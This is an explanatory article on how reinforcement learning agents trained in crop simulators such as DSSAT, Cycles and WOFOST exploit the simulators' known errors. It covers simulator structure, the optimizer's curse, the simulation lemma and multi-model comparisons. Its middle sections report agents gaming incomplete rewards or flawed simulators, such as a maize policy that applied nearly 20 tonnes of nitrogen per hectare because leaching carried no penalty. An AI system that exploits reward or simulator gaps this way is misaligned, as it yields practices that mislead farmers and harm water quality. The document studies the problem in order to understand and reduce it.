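# How optimizing agents exploit the known errors of scientific simulators: the case of crop models

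## Crop simulators and how an agent is trained in one

A process-based crop model is a computer program that simulates, usually day by day, how a crop and its soil respond to weather and management. Agronomists use such models to compare fertilizer plans, irrigation schedules or cultivars without planting a field for each. Computer scientists also use them to train software agents by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The agent decides when to fertilize or irrigate, the crop model computes what happens in the field, and a formula converts the outcome into a score, called the reward. *gym-DSSAT* (Gautron, Padrón and colleagues, 2022) dates the first agent of this kind to 1999. That agent learned to sow and fertilize simulated wheat but did not beat an expert's plan.

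Later agents often beat the expert's plan in simulation. But every crop model is wrong about real fields in some respects, and if an error makes a practice look more profitable than it is, training will tend to favor that practice. Simulator exploitation is behavior that earns simulated reward only because the simulator is wrong. Crop models are a good test case because agronomists have documented many of their errors and measured how much the models disagree.

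### What a crop model computes in one day

For example, to run the maize model in DSSAT (the Decision Support System for Agrotechnology Transfer), a user supplies weather records, a soil description and a management plan. According to DSSAT's *Models Overview*, the program then uses equations to calculate rates of growth and development, and adds these up in daily or hourly steps over the season.

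The simulator tracks the crop's stage by accumulated warmth. Each day it averages the highest and lowest temperatures, subtracts a base temperature and adds the remainder to a running total of degree-days. *The Decision Support System for Agrotechnology Transfer (DSSAT) crop modeling ecosystem* (Boote, Hoogenboom and colleagues, 2025) gives a base of 8 °C for maize, so a day with a high of 28 °C and a low of 14 °C adds 13 degree-days. One example cultivar in the paper needs 800 degree-days from silking, when silks emerge from the ear, to maturity. That takes about 62 such days, and more in a cool summer. The paper also reports simulations of three hypothetical cultivars sown on the same April day at Ames, Iowa. The earliest matured in 122 days and yielded 11,504 kg of grain per hectare. The latest, which could also set more kernels per plant, took 140 days and yielded 13,601 kg.

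DSSAT's standard maize model, CERES-Maize, calculates growth in dry matter directly from sunlight, using an efficiency factor. A larger leaf area captures more light, so a crop that builds its canopy early has an advantage for the rest of the season. Shortages of water or nitrogen reduce daily growth below what the light would allow.

The program tracks soil water to determine whether the crop has enough. It adds rain and irrigation, and subtracts surface runoff, drainage, evaporation from the soil and transpiration through the leaves. It splits rainfall into runoff and infiltration with the curve number method, which assumes that soil can retain some maximum depth of water before runoff begins. A curve number of 100 represents soil that can retain no water, according to a review of hydrologic models by the Queensland Government, and the number falls toward 35 as the capacity grows. Water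 that soaks in drains through the soil layers as if through a stack of leaking buckets. DSSAT's *Soil water* defines each layer by its water content at the wilting point, after free drainage and at saturation. Roots draw on all the layers they reach. If they cannot supply what the canopy would transpire that day, the program multiplies photosynthesis by a drought factor between 0 and 1.

The nitrogen account works similarly. Fertilizer and decomposing organic matter add nitrogen to the soil, and the crop takes up the smaller of its demand and the soil's supply. If supply stays short, the simulated leaves shrink, photosynthesize less and die sooner. Nitrogen that the crop doesn't take up can remain in the soil, pass into soil microbes, leach downward as nitrate or escape as gas. The gases include ammonia from fertilizer and nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that microbes produce from nitrate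 and ammonium.

Runoff and leaching both pollute water, but a simulator may model only one of them. Runoff carries soil and nutrients away over the surface, and a single storm on freshly fertilized ground can cause it. Leaching occurs when water that has soaked into the soil carries dissolved nitrate below the roots and toward groundwater, sometimes long after the farmer applied it. *WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025), a training environment for crop management, counts a day of nutrient runoff when fertilizer has built up on the soil surface and rain or irrigation follows. Boote and colleagues list plant uptake, capture by microbes, leaching and gas losses as the processes that remove soil nitrogen in DSSAT, but they do not list runoff. Going by that list, an agent in DSSAT could spread fertilizer just before a storm and lose none of it to runoff.

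### Structure, parameters and calibration

The missing runoff entry is an error in model structure, meaning the processes a model includes and the equations it uses for them. DSSAT's developers found another structural error in their evaporation routine. When researchers compared it with field measurements of water vapor leaving the soil and crop, the simulated evaporation from the soil was too high, and the developers stopped using the routine as the default. Most crop models also omit damage from insects, diseases or nematodes, Boote and colleagues note. An agent trained in one of these models never loses a crop to disease, whatever it does. An equation may also hold in one setting and be doubtful in another. The Queensland Government review describes the curve number method as well tested on dryland soils but not on irrigated ones, where an agent that controls irrigation would work.

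Some simulators let users choose between model structures. Connolly's *Simulating infiltration and the water balance in cropping systems with APSIM SWIM* describes how the crop simulator APSIM can compute infiltration either by curve number or with SWIM, a more detailed soil water model. The same storm on the same field can produce different amounts of runoff under the two options.

Parameters are the numbers inside the equations. CERES-Maize has six that describe a cultivar, and CROPGRO, the DSSAT model for soybean and many other crops, has 18. Boote and colleagues call these cultivar parameters artificial constructs that mimic genetic traits, with only weak links so far to actual genes. A wrong value causes errors even when the equation is right. If the cultivar in the example above needs 800 degree-days to ripen but the value in its file is 840, the model will predict maturity about three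 days late in that warm weather, and later still in a cool autumn.

Calibration, the fitting of parameters to observations, reduces such errors where data exist. Solow and colleagues calibrated the timing of growth stages for 32 grape cultivars, using 6 to 15 years of records for each. For ten of the cultivars, they compared their parameters with those from an earlier study. The new parameters reduced the average error, summed over bud break, bloom and the onset of ripening, from 17.3 days to 15.6. All the improvement came in the stages before ripening, and the error for the onset of ripening rose slightly. For Chardonnay, the total error rose from 15.6 days to 19.1.

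A close fit can also hide a faulty structure. Suppose a model simulates too much evaporation from the soil. Calibration against yields may compensate by giving the roots access to more water than they really have, so that the simulated harvests match the records. They will match only while the management resembles that in the records, and a trained agent may irrigate quite differently. One benefit of SWIM, according to Connolly, is that users can set its parameters from independent measurements at points in the soil instead of fitting them to observed soil water or runoff. Even careful calibration doesn't remove structural differences between models, which still disagree after being fitted to the same data.

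### One season of maize

Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, trained an agent on maize in Florida, simulated with DSSAT. Each day the agent received 28 numbers, including the growth stage, leaf area, rainfall, temperature, soil water and the nitrate leached that day. It then chose one of 25 combinations of nitrogen (0, 40, 80, 120 or 160 kg per hectare) and water (0, 6, 12, 18 or 24 liters per square meter), and on most days a sensible choice is to apply neither.

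The reward approximated profit in dollars per hectare. Every kilogram of nitrogen cost 0.79 and every liter of water per square meter cost 1.1, charged on the day of use. Income came only at harvest, at 0.158 per kilogram of grain. Over the whole season the rewards therefore add up to

0.158 × yield − 0.79 × nitrogen − 1.1 × water.

The agent starts with no knowledge of agronomy. Its policy, the rule for choosing an action from what it observes, comes from a neural network that takes in the day's 28 numbers and estimates how much reward will follow each of the 25 actions by harvest. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, but during training it sometimes picks at random so that it can discover alternatives. After an action, the training algorithm compares the network's estimate with the reward received plus the highest estimate for the following day, discounted by one percent,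 and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. At first, only the estimates for the last days before harvest reflect the value of the grain. Over repeated seasons, the estimates for earlier days come to reflect it too, until the estimate for an early dose of fertilizer includes the grain it will produce months later.

The policy that Tao and colleagues trained for profit applied 200 kg of nitrogen and 120 liters of water and harvested 10,852 kg of grain, for a profit of about 1,425. A plan from a production guide for Florida growers used 360 kg and 394 liters in the same simulated season, harvested 10,772 kg and earned 984. However, a farmer cannot readily obtain 16 of the 28 numbers the policy uses, such as daily leaching and nitrogen uptake. When the researchers repeated the training with only the other 12, every policy ended up applying no fertilizer or water. To get around this, they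 trained a second network to imitate the original policy using only those 12 numbers, and it earned nearly the same simulated profit.

This kind of learning needs far more seasons than any farm can supply. Gautron, Padrón and colleagues, in *Learning Crop Management by Reinforcement* (2023), trained a fertilizer policy over a million simulated seasons. A season lasted 160 days on average and each day took 2.56 milliseconds to simulate on a laptop, so the simulation alone amounts to roughly five days of computing. A real field with one crop a year would need a million years. Solow and colleagues also point out that an agent exploring freely on a real farm could kill crops and degrade the soil.

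### The simulators and their training interfaces

Crop models had to be modified before an agent could be trained in them. A DSSAT user would write the management plan in advance, run the program and read the results after the simulated crop had matured. Gautron and colleagues modified DSSAT to pause each simulated day, accept an action and return the new state of the field. Their interface follows Gym, a convention OpenAI introduced so that any learning algorithm can work with any simulated environment.

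DSSAT grew out of a project that the US Agency for International Development funded from 1982, and it now covers more than 40 crops. APSIM, the Agricultural Production Systems Simulator, has been in continuous development since the early 1990s, and its users have added modules for many crops, including uncommon ones. WOFOST, short for World Food Studies, simulates how annual crops grow when water and nutrients are limited. Researchers often use it to study climate change because it represents the effect of carbon dioxide on growth. Cycles simulates several crops and the carbon and nitrogen in the soil over many years, so it is suited to studying crop rotation.

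Four interfaces recur in the research on trained agents. Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis (2021) connected an agent to LINTUL-3, a wheat model from the same software collection as WOFOST, in *CropGym*. Turchetta, Corinzia and colleagues (2022) connected one to Cycles in *Learning Long-Term Crop Management Strategies with CyclesGym*. The table lists each interface in its original or standard form.

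| Interface | Crop model | Crops | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| gym-DSSAT | DSSAT | Maize | Nitrogen and irrigation, daily |
| CropGym | LINTUL-3 | Winter wheat | Nitrogen, weekly |
| CyclesGym | Cycles | Maize and soybeans | Nitrogen, weekly; crop and planting week, yearly |
| WOFOSTGym | WOFOST | 23 annual and two perennial crops | Nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and irrigation, daily by default; also planting and harvest |

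None of the four environments runs APSIM. Researchers continue to build on these environments. In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave gym-DSSAT, WOFOSTGym and CyclesGym a common text interface and trained language models to manage the simulated crops.

### A wrong simulator and an incomplete reward

An agent can learn bad farming practices because the simulator predicts the wrong outcome or because the reward leaves out something that matters, and these two causes are easy to confuse.

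The planning task in CyclesGym appears to contain a prediction error. At the start of each year, the agent chose maize or soybeans and a planting week between early April and mid-June, and its reward was profit. It learned to plant soybeans around the beginning of April, which lengthened their growth before flowering and raised the yield. On a real farm, a freeze can destroy a crop planted that early. Turchetta and colleagues saw no such failure in any of their simulations, and they suggested that a parameter for cold tolerance and damage may be too low in Cycles. If so, the error was in how Cycles simulated the crop's response to cold, and the reward was sound, since losing a crop to a freeze would have reduced the agent's profit.

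Tao and colleagues produced a clear case of an incomplete reward when they repeated their Florida training in the same simulator with the price of nitrogen set to zero. The new policy applied 19,920 kg of nitrogen per hectare over the season, about 55 times what the production guide recommends, and harvested 10,865 kg of grain, only 13 kg more than the policy trained with a price on nitrogen. DSSAT calculated that 6,205 kg of nitrogen leached from each hectare, compared with 36 kg under the other policy, but the reward included no penalty for leaching.

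The two faults need different remedies. Modeling frost better in Cycles would discourage risky planting dates but wouldn't reduce wasted fertilizer. A penalty in the reward for nitrogen use or leaching would stop the waste, but the agent would still plant soybeans in April. A single policy can have both faults. The incomplete reward led the agent to apply nearly 20 tonnes of nitrogen per hectare to maize, and probably no one has tested DSSAT against a field that received that much, so the simulated yield is doubtful too.

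## Why optimization finds the places where a simulator is wrong

Training in a simulator compares a very large number of policies and keeps the one with the highest simulated reward. A policy can score well because it is good or because the simulator overrates it, and the score does not show which. The winner is therefore likely to be a policy that the simulator overrates, even if the simulator's errors average zero. The problem can be much worse if the simulator consistently overrates some practice that its calibration data never covered. The reasoning below assumes that the reward counts everything that matters and that only the simulator's predictions are at fault.

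### Errors that average zero

Suppose an agronomist calibrates a crop model to one set of field trials. Trials on other plots or in other years would have produced slightly different parameters, which would have raised the simulated values of some policies and lowered others. Suppose too that each policy's simulated value, averaged over all the calibrations the agronomist might have ended up with, equals its true value. If the agronomist picks one policy in advance and simulates only that one, the estimate is right on average.

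The estimate for the best-scoring policy tends to be too high, even when the simulator's errors average zero. Suppose two policies each truly earn $1,000 per hectare, and the simulator independently overstates or understates each by $100 with equal probability. In three cases out of four, at least one policy scores $1,100, and the optimizer picks it. In the fourth, both score $900. The winner therefore scores $1,050 on average, although neither policy earns more than $1,000.

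Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this excess the simulation optimization bias. They work on robots and define it as

E[max over policies of estimated return] − max over policies of E[return].

The return is the total reward from one run, such as a season, and E is the average over the possible simulators. The first term is the optimizer's average reported score, and the second is the most that any single policy can actually earn on average. In the example, the bias is $1,050 − $1,000 = $50.

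The bias can never be negative. In every possible simulator, the highest score is at least as high as the score of any given policy. The average highest score is therefore at least that policy's average score, which is its true value. This holds for every policy, including the truly best one. The bias is zero only if a truly best policy scores highest in every possible simulator. Muratore and colleagues get the same result from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, because the maximum is a convex function. They credit Hobbs and Hepenstal with an early proof, for linear programs, in a 1989 article in *Water Resources Research*.

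*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a closely related bias in decision analysis. It defines disappointment as the expected difference between the chosen option's estimated value and its true value. Disappointment equals the simulation optimization bias plus the expected difference in true value between the best policy and the chosen one. If all the options are equally good, the two measures are equal. For that case, with independent and normally distributed errors, Smith and Winkler calculated a disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations when choosing among three options and 1.54 among ten. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces these figures and gives a short proof.

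Suppose that every crop management policy truly earns $1,000 per hectare and that the simulator's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of $100. The best of 10 policies will appear to earn about $1,154, the best of 100 about $1,251 and the best of 1,000 about $1,324. The increase slows as more policies are tested, and the best of a million would appear to earn only about $1,490. A farmer who followed the best of the 1,000 policies would expect about $1,324 per hectare but earn $1,000.

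Errors in real crop models are correlated across policies, because most faults affect many policies at once. A model that converts sunlight into growth too efficiently overrates every policy, and the part of the error they share doesn't affect which one wins. If the errors of any two policies have a correlation of 0.75, the best of 1,000 appears to earn about $1,162, compared with $1,324 when errors are independent. With perfect correlation the bias disappears, although all the scores may be far too high or too low in any one simulator. Negative correlation makes the bias larger. In the example with two policies, if one is overrated whenever the other is underrated, the winner always scores $1,100.

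The number of possible policies is a poor guide to the bias, because similar policies have correlated errors. The maize agent that Tao and colleagues trained had 25 actions to choose from each day, which allows 25^160 schedules over a 160-day season. But two schedules that differ on a single day share nearly all of their simulated season, and therefore nearly all of their error. The bias depends more on how many substantially different strategies the agent can reach.

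True differences between the policies reduce the problem. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives results for three policies whose true values are evenly spaced. With errors of $100, as before, and true values of $900, $1,000 and $1,100, the optimizer picks the best policy 73 percent of the time and the expected disappointment is $54. With true values of $800, $1,000 and $1,200, it picks the best policy 92 percent of the time and the expected disappointment falls to $21. The original article gave $22 instead of $54 for the first case because of a mistake in its simulation.

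Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation before ranking the options. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities this requires. Muratore and colleagues instead average each policy's score over many randomly drawn versions of the simulator, and they prove that the bias shrinks or stays the same as the number of versions increases. But they assume that the real system lies within the range of the simulated ones, and they acknowledge that no one can guarantee this.

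### Errors outside the calibration data

Averaging does not help when every version of the simulator is wrong in the same direction. In an invented example, a simulator calculates yield in kilograms per hectare from the season's irrigation I, in millimeters:

simulated yield = 8,000 + 10 × I − 0.01 × I²

The real crop follows this curve up to 300 mm. Beyond that, waterlogged soil deprives the roots of oxygen, and the crop loses a further 0.05 × (I − 300)². The simulator has no equation for waterlogging, but it fits its calibration data perfectly because every trial used less than 300 mm.

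| Irrigation (mm) | Simulated yield (kg) | True yield (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 300 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| 333 | 10,222 | 10,167 |
| 500 | 10,500 | 8,500 |

An optimizer that maximizes yield chooses 500 mm of irrigation, where the simulated curve stops rising. The simulator predicts 10,500 kg, but the farmer harvests 8,500 kg, only 500 kg more than with no irrigation. Stopping at 300 mm, the edge of the data, would have produced 10,100 kg. The true optimum is 333 mm, which produces about 10,167 kg.

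More trials below 300 mm would not reveal the fault. Varying the parameters at random would not reveal it either, because changing the 10 and the 0.01 only produces other curves without waterlogging. An analyst could average over thousands of these curves and bring the simulation optimization bias, measured against the average curve, close to zero, but the optimizer would still choose about 500 mm.

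The loss depends heavily on the direction of the error. Suppose the simulator includes waterlogging but the real soil drains so well that it never occurs. The simulated and real yield curves are then swapped, so the error at each level of irrigation is as large as before. The optimizer now chooses 333 mm and the farmer harvests 10,222 kg, which is 278 kg below the best possible yield. The loss in the original example was 1,667 kg, six times as much. Optimization favors practices whose yields the simulator overestimates over those whose yields it underestimates. The farmer probably wouldn't notice the missed yield, because the harvest is slightly better than predicted.

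*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) describes the same mechanism for models learned from data. Where the data are sparse, the model may make an action look much better than it is, and this draws the new policy toward those situations. In the paper's helicopter example, an engineer fits the model to flights near the desired path, and the policy computed from that model then steers into regions where the model is poor. Turchetta and colleagues suspect that Cycles understates frost damage. If it does, the soybeans their agent planted around the beginning of April would fit this pattern.

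### How daily errors add up over a season

The irrigation example has a single decision, but an agent in a crop simulator acts throughout the season, and each day's prediction starts from the result of the last. A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how far such errors can accumulate. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to a 2002 article by Kearns and Singh. The lemma compares the value of one policy in the simulator with its value in the real system. Suppose a season has H days and each day's reward lies between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in a day's expected reward. Let ε_T be the largest error in the probabilities of the next day's state, adding up the absolute differences over all possible states. Then

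|true value − simulated value| ≤ ε_R × H + ε_T × H(H − 1)/4.

Errors in the reward add up, one per day. Errors in the predicted state can do more harm in a long season, because an error on the first day can make the reward wrong on every later day, an error on the second day can affect one day fewer, and so on. The second term therefore grows with roughly the square of H.

Most of a crop agent's income arrives at harvest, so it is easier to consider how much the simulated and real crops could differ by then. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the simulator's probability distribution and the real system's. If the simulator misplaces at most 1 percent of the probability each day, at least 99 percent of the previous day's overlap remains, so after 160 days the overlap could be as low as 0.99^160, or about 20 percent. The simulated and true average harvests could then differ by up to 80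 percent of the range between the worst harvest and the best. With 0.1 percent misplaced each day, the limit is about 15 percent of the range. These worst cases occur only if every error pushes the crop in the same direction and the crop never recovers.

This way of counting errors is too strict for many crop models, which predict a single next state instead of a set of probabilities once the weather is fixed. If the simulated crop weighs 5,001 kg and the real one 5,000, the lemma counts that day's prediction as completely wrong. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a small distance between the predicted and real states is enough if the policy's value changes smoothly with the state, in which case a one-kilogram error would matter very little.

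What matters in that case is whether small differences grow or fade. A proof in *On Training in Imagination* (2026) supposes that the simulator adds an error of at most ε each day and that existing differences grow by a factor of at most L. After t days the simulated state is off by at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)).

The factor L includes the agent's behavior, since the agent may irrigate differently when it observes a different crop. If L is 0.9, the total error never exceeds 10 times the daily error. If L is 1.05, it can reach 121 times the daily error after 40 days. L may be above 1 for a young crop, because extra leaf area captures more light and produces still more leaf. Once the canopy captures nearly all the light, an error in leaf area has little effect on growth.

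### Why accuracy on past records is not enough

The simulation lemma requires a bound on the largest error over all states and actions. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this is hard to achieve or even assess in practice. Crop modelers usually report an average error over the fields in their records. Jiang's version of the lemma also uses an average, but over the states that the new policy would visit in the real system, whereas the records come from the policies that farmers and researchers followed.

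Suppose soil was waterlogged on one in every 1,000 recorded days, and a simulator's error is 100 percent on those days and zero on all others. Its average error on the records is 0.1 percent. Under a policy that keeps the soil waterlogged half the time, its average error would be 50 percent.

An average error on past data therefore limits the error under a new policy only if the data cover what that policy does. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) defines a coverage constant as the largest ratio between how often the new policy visits a situation and how often the data include it. The paper's upper bound on the error in a policy's value is proportional to this constant, which is 500 in the waterlogging example. If the policy visits a situation that the data never include, as at 500 mm of irrigation, the constant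 is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error.

Ross and Bagnell's guarantee contains two such ratios, one for the policy used as a comparison and one for the policy that training produces. The first is unavoidable, since nobody can expect to match a good policy that relies on situations absent from the data. The second is more troublesome because the modeler doesn't know, when collecting the data, which policy training will produce. This ratio can be arbitrarily large, and the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the one that generated the data. Ross and Bagnell construct cases in which the real loss equals their limit, so a better proof from the same assumptions would not remove the problem.

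How much a simulator's average error understates its error in difficult regions varies by task. Dann and colleagues fitted simulators for five control tasks to data in which they had deliberately underrepresented the difficult regions, such as contact with the ground or a joint reaching its limit. They then measured the prediction error in those regions and over all states. For a pendulum, the error in the difficult regions was more than three times the overall error, 0.178 against 0.055. For a two-legged running robot, the two errors were almost the same, 0.235 and 0.232. In the other three tasks, the error in the difficult regions was about 40 percent higher than the overall error.

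### When a simulator's errors do no harm

Not every error leads to a bad policy. An optimizer chooses a worse policy over the best one only if the simulator overrates the worse one enough to outweigh its real disadvantage. In the irrigation example, the simulator overrates 500 mm by 2,000 kg and the true optimum of 333 mm by 56 kg, a difference of 1,944 kg. The real disadvantage of 500 mm is 1,667 kg, so the error is just large enough to make 500 mm look better.

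An error that affects all policies equally never meets this condition. If the simulator also added 1,000 kg to the yield at every level of irrigation, its forecasts would be worse, but the optimizer would still choose the same level. Errors about bad practices are harmless too, as long as the simulator still ranks those practices below the best one. Lobel and Parr show that the true loss from using the simulator is at most the error in the value of the truly best policy plus the error in the value of the chosen one. This bound is reassuring only after training, because until then any policy that the simulator overrates might be chosen.

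Whether an error matters can also depend on prices. If each millimeter of water costs as much as 5 kg of grain, simulated profit peaks at 250 mm, where the simulator is accurate, so the missing waterlogging does not affect the choice. The same is true at any price of 4 kg or more. If the simulator also overstates all yields by 20 percent, water looks more productive than it is, and at the 5 kg price the optimizer chooses 292 mm. But profit changes slowly near its peak, so the mistake lowers the farmer's profit by the equivalent of only 17 kg of grain per hectare.

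Some details have no effect on the reward. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that ignored the static would predict the scene badly but would still give every policy its correct value. Similarly, if a crop model misjudged how much leftover nitrogen leaches away after harvest, an agent rewarded only for this year's profit would still choose the same policy. The error would matter if the reward included a charge for leaching, or if the agent also managed the next crop on that soil.

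An error that is harmless in a narrow search may cause large losses in a wider one. In the irrigation example, if water is free and the optimizer is limited to 300 mm, it chooses 300 mm, and the farmer loses only 67 kg compared with the true optimum. The loss grows to 267 kg with a limit of 400 mm and to 1,667 kg with a limit of 500 mm. The simulated yield rises each time, from 10,100 kg to 10,400 and then to 10,500, while the real harvest falls.

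## How far crop models disagree and where they are wrong

Whether an agent will find a harmful error depends on where a crop model is wrong, in which direction and by how much. Much of what agronomists know about this comes from the Agricultural Model Intercomparison and Improvement Project (AgMIP), in which research groups from many countries run their models on the same fields with the same weather, soil and management records. Differences between their results must therefore come from the models or from how people set them up. These comparisons did not involve agents, so we can only infer from them what an agent would do.

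### Simulated yields before and after calibration

Asseng and colleagues (2013), in *Uncertainty in simulating wheat yields under climate change*, compared 27 wheat models at one site each in the Netherlands, Argentina, India and Australia. The modelers first simulated yields without seeing the measured ones. Their results varied widely, although the median was close to the measured yield. They then received the measured yields and detailed growth data, and calibrated their models fully. After that, more than half of the simulated yields fell within 13.5 percent of the measured ones, about the usual variation within a wheat field experiment.

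The maize comparison had a similar design. Bassu, Brisson and colleagues (2014), in *How do various maize crop models vary in their responses to climate change factors?*, ran 23 models at sites in France, Iowa, Brazil and Tanzania. At first the modelers knew only the soil, the management and the dates of flowering and maturity. Later they received the starting condition of the soil and measurements of leaf area, crop weight, yield, water and nitrogen. Stöckle and Kemanian (2020), in *Can Crop Models Identify Critical Gaps in Genetics, Environment, and Management Interactions?*, report that the range containing the middle half of the simulated yields was 2 to 4 tonnes per hectare wide with limited information, depending on the site, and about 1 tonne wide with full information. In a similar comparison of 13 rice models, simulated yields differed by up to a factor of two before full calibration.

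The improvement is partly an artifact of the design, because in the second round the modelers were fitting their models to yields they had already seen. A good match shows that a model can reproduce one season at one site, but not that it would predict the next season, or the same season under different management.

The Florida maize agent's plan earned $441 more per hectare than the growers' guide in simulation, almost entirely by saving fertilizer and water. At the study's grain price, $441 buys about 2,790 kg of maize, so the real advantage would disappear if DSSAT overstated the yield of the agent's plan by that much relative to the guide's. An error that large is within the spread among maize models before full calibration, but well outside the spread of the middle half of models afterward. However, these spreads describe disagreement about a single management plan, and a model could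 be right about the guide's plan and wrong about the agent's.

For training an agent, how much the yield changes with the plan matters more than the yield under any one plan. Suppose two calibrated models both simulate 10,000 kg of maize per hectare with 150 kg of nitrogen, but another 50 kg of nitrogen adds 100 kg of grain in the first model and 600 kg in the second. At the Florida prices, 50 kg of nitrogen costs as much as 250 kg of grain, so an agent would apply the extra dose only in the second model. Measuring the yield at 150 kg of nitrogen wouldn't show which model is right, because both simulate the same yield there.

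AgMIP has measured such responses for temperature and carbon dioxide, and calibration reduced the disagreement between models much less for these. Bassu and colleagues found that maize models gave the same responses whether they were calibrated with limited or full information. At the Tanzanian site, the middle half of the models simulated yield losses of 3.4 to 9.8 percent for each degree of warming. One reason the disagreement persisted is that the modelers adjusted cultivar traits and soil properties but no parameters that govern photosynthesis or the response to temperature. Calibrating those parameters might have reduced it more, but data from one season at one site contain little information about them.

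Asseng and colleagues simulated wheat in a hotter climate with more carbon dioxide and measured how much the models disagreed about the change in yield. The standard deviation was 20 to 30 percent of the mean, and full calibration lowered it by 2 to 7 percentage points. Keeping only the half of the models that had best matched measured yields across the four sites raised it by about 2 points, so past accuracy was a poor guide to which models would agree under new conditions.

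Published evaluations of crop models often look better than this. Stöckle and Kemanian cite a review of 215 papers that found typical errors of about 10 percent for maize and rice yields and 20 percent for wheat, but they object that these pooled figures hide many poor individual results. They think models simulate growth fairly easily when the crop has what it needs, but the quality of the simulations varies much more when several stresses limit the yield without destroying the crop. An agent that cuts fertilizer and water to save money would move its crop toward those conditions.

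### Predicting growth stages at unseen sites

Two studies of wheat in Australia and France were stricter, because the organizers withheld the evaluation data from the modelers throughout. The modeling groups had to predict phenology, the timing of the crop's growth stages. In *Multi-model evaluation of phenology prediction for wheat in Australia* (Wallach, Palosuo and colleagues, 2021), 28 groups received weather, soil and management data for 42 combinations of site and sowing date. For 24 of these, they also received the dates of the growth stages, which they used to calibrate their models. The other 18, used for evaluation, came from different sites and a different year.

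The groups predicted how many days the crop would take from sowing to stem elongation, flowering and maturity. The median group was wrong by 9 days on average, the best by 6 and the worst by 20. Uncertainty in the observed dates was less than 2 days, so it explains little of the error. In the French study, which tested 27 groups on stem elongation and heading, errors ranged from 3 to 13 days, with a median of 6.

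The researchers also tried two rules that need no crop model. The first assumed that a stage always takes the same number of days, and four of the 28 groups did no better than that in Australia. The second assumed that a stage always requires the same sum of daily temperatures, for example 1,476 degree-days from sowing to flowering, and nine groups did no better than that. The added equations for day length, winter chilling and stress improved the predictions in only about two-thirds of the models.

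Some of the largest disagreements were over the date of emergence, when shoots appear above the soil. Nobody had recorded emergence dates, so the groups could not calibrate to them. For the French sites, the models simulated emergence after 10 days on average, with a standard deviation of 4 days between groups. For the Australian sites, the average was 15 days and the standard deviation 18, and one simulated crop took 107 days. Wallach and colleagues suggest that dry soil and uncertainty about its starting condition may explain the Australian results. If a simulator exaggerates how long dry soil delays emergence, irrigation at sowing will appear to add weeks of growth, and an agent could learn to irrigate fields that would have done nearly as well without irrigation.

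Errors in the later stages matter for fertilizer because, in France, the recommended dates for the second and third nitrogen applications are close to stem elongation and heading. If a simulator had the median French error, an agent that learned fixed calendar dates from it would apply these doses about a week early or late. An agent that acts on the growth stage could do better if someone observes the stage in the field instead of taking it from the simulator.

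These results also come from a relatively easy task. Both sets of fields were conventionally managed wheat in the same country, and the Australian trials supplied enough nutrients that shortages did not limit the crop. Wallach and colleagues call this interpolation, and they caution that errors could behave very differently in extrapolation, when the calibration data don't represent the conditions being predicted. A trained policy may well require the crop model to extrapolate, since training is meant to find something better than conventional management.

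### Different results from the same model

Several groups in these studies used the same model but produced different predictions. *The chaos in calibrating crop models* (Wallach, Palosuo and colleagues, 2021) examines why. Each group calibrated in its usual way and then answered a questionnaire about its choices. Four groups used the same model and the same French observations, but their average errors on the calibration data were 3.9, 4.9, 6.8 and 12.8 days. The fourth group therefore did not closely match even the dates it had been given.

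The groups differed on nearly every decision. For the French data, the number of parameters they adjusted ranged from one to nine. Three groups that shared another model adjusted nine, four and two parameters for the Australian data. Most groups minimized the sum of squared errors, but four judged the fit by eye or by a loose combination of statistics. Slightly more than half of the groups that looked for a single best set of values searched by trial and error. Some groups fitted every recorded stage, while others fitted only the stages they had to predict. The groups also fixed the remaining parameters at different values, which could explain part of the difference in errors.

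Even for a careful group, different combinations of parameters can fit the data equally well. For example, suppose wheat grown at a constant 15 °C flowers after 100 days. A base temperature of 0 °C with a requirement of 1,500 degree-days fits this exactly, and so does a base of 5 °C with a requirement of 1,000. At 12 °C, the wheat flowers after 125 days in the first version and 143 in the second. Records from a 15 °C season could not be used to distinguish the two versions, but an agent that moved sowing into a cooler part of the year would get quite different results from them.

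### How much comes from parameters and how much from structure

Because some groups shared a model and others didn't, the data can show roughly how much of the disagreement comes from model structure and how much from parameters. In *Why is there so much variability in crop multi-model studies?* (Wallach, Palosuo and colleagues, 2025), the researchers reanalyzed the wheat predictions of 30 groups, which used 23 model structures between them. They treated each simulated date as a sum:

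simulated date = overall average + effect of structure + effect of parameters

They assumed that the two effects are independent, in which case the variances add up:

total variance = structure variance + parameter variance

Differences between groups with the same structure can only come from parameters, so they measure the parameter variance. The differences between structures that remain after accounting for parameter variance give the structure variance. The table gives the results for the stages with calibration data. Apache and Bermude are the French varieties, and Janz is the Australian one. The shares are averages over individual fields, so they can differ slightly from the ratio of the variances.

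| Variety | Stage | Parameter variance (days²) | Structure variance (days²) | Share from parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | Stem elongation | 52.9 | 4.3 | 93% |
| Apache | Heading | 26.8 | 9.7 | 81% |
| Bermude | Stem elongation | 71.3 | 10.9 | 92% |
| Bermude | Heading | 36.4 | 12.7 | 80% |
| Janz | Stem elongation | 102.9 | 45.7 | 66% |
| Janz | Flowering | 47.1 | 48.4 | 49% |
| Janz | Maturity | 30.3 | 90.7 | 24% |

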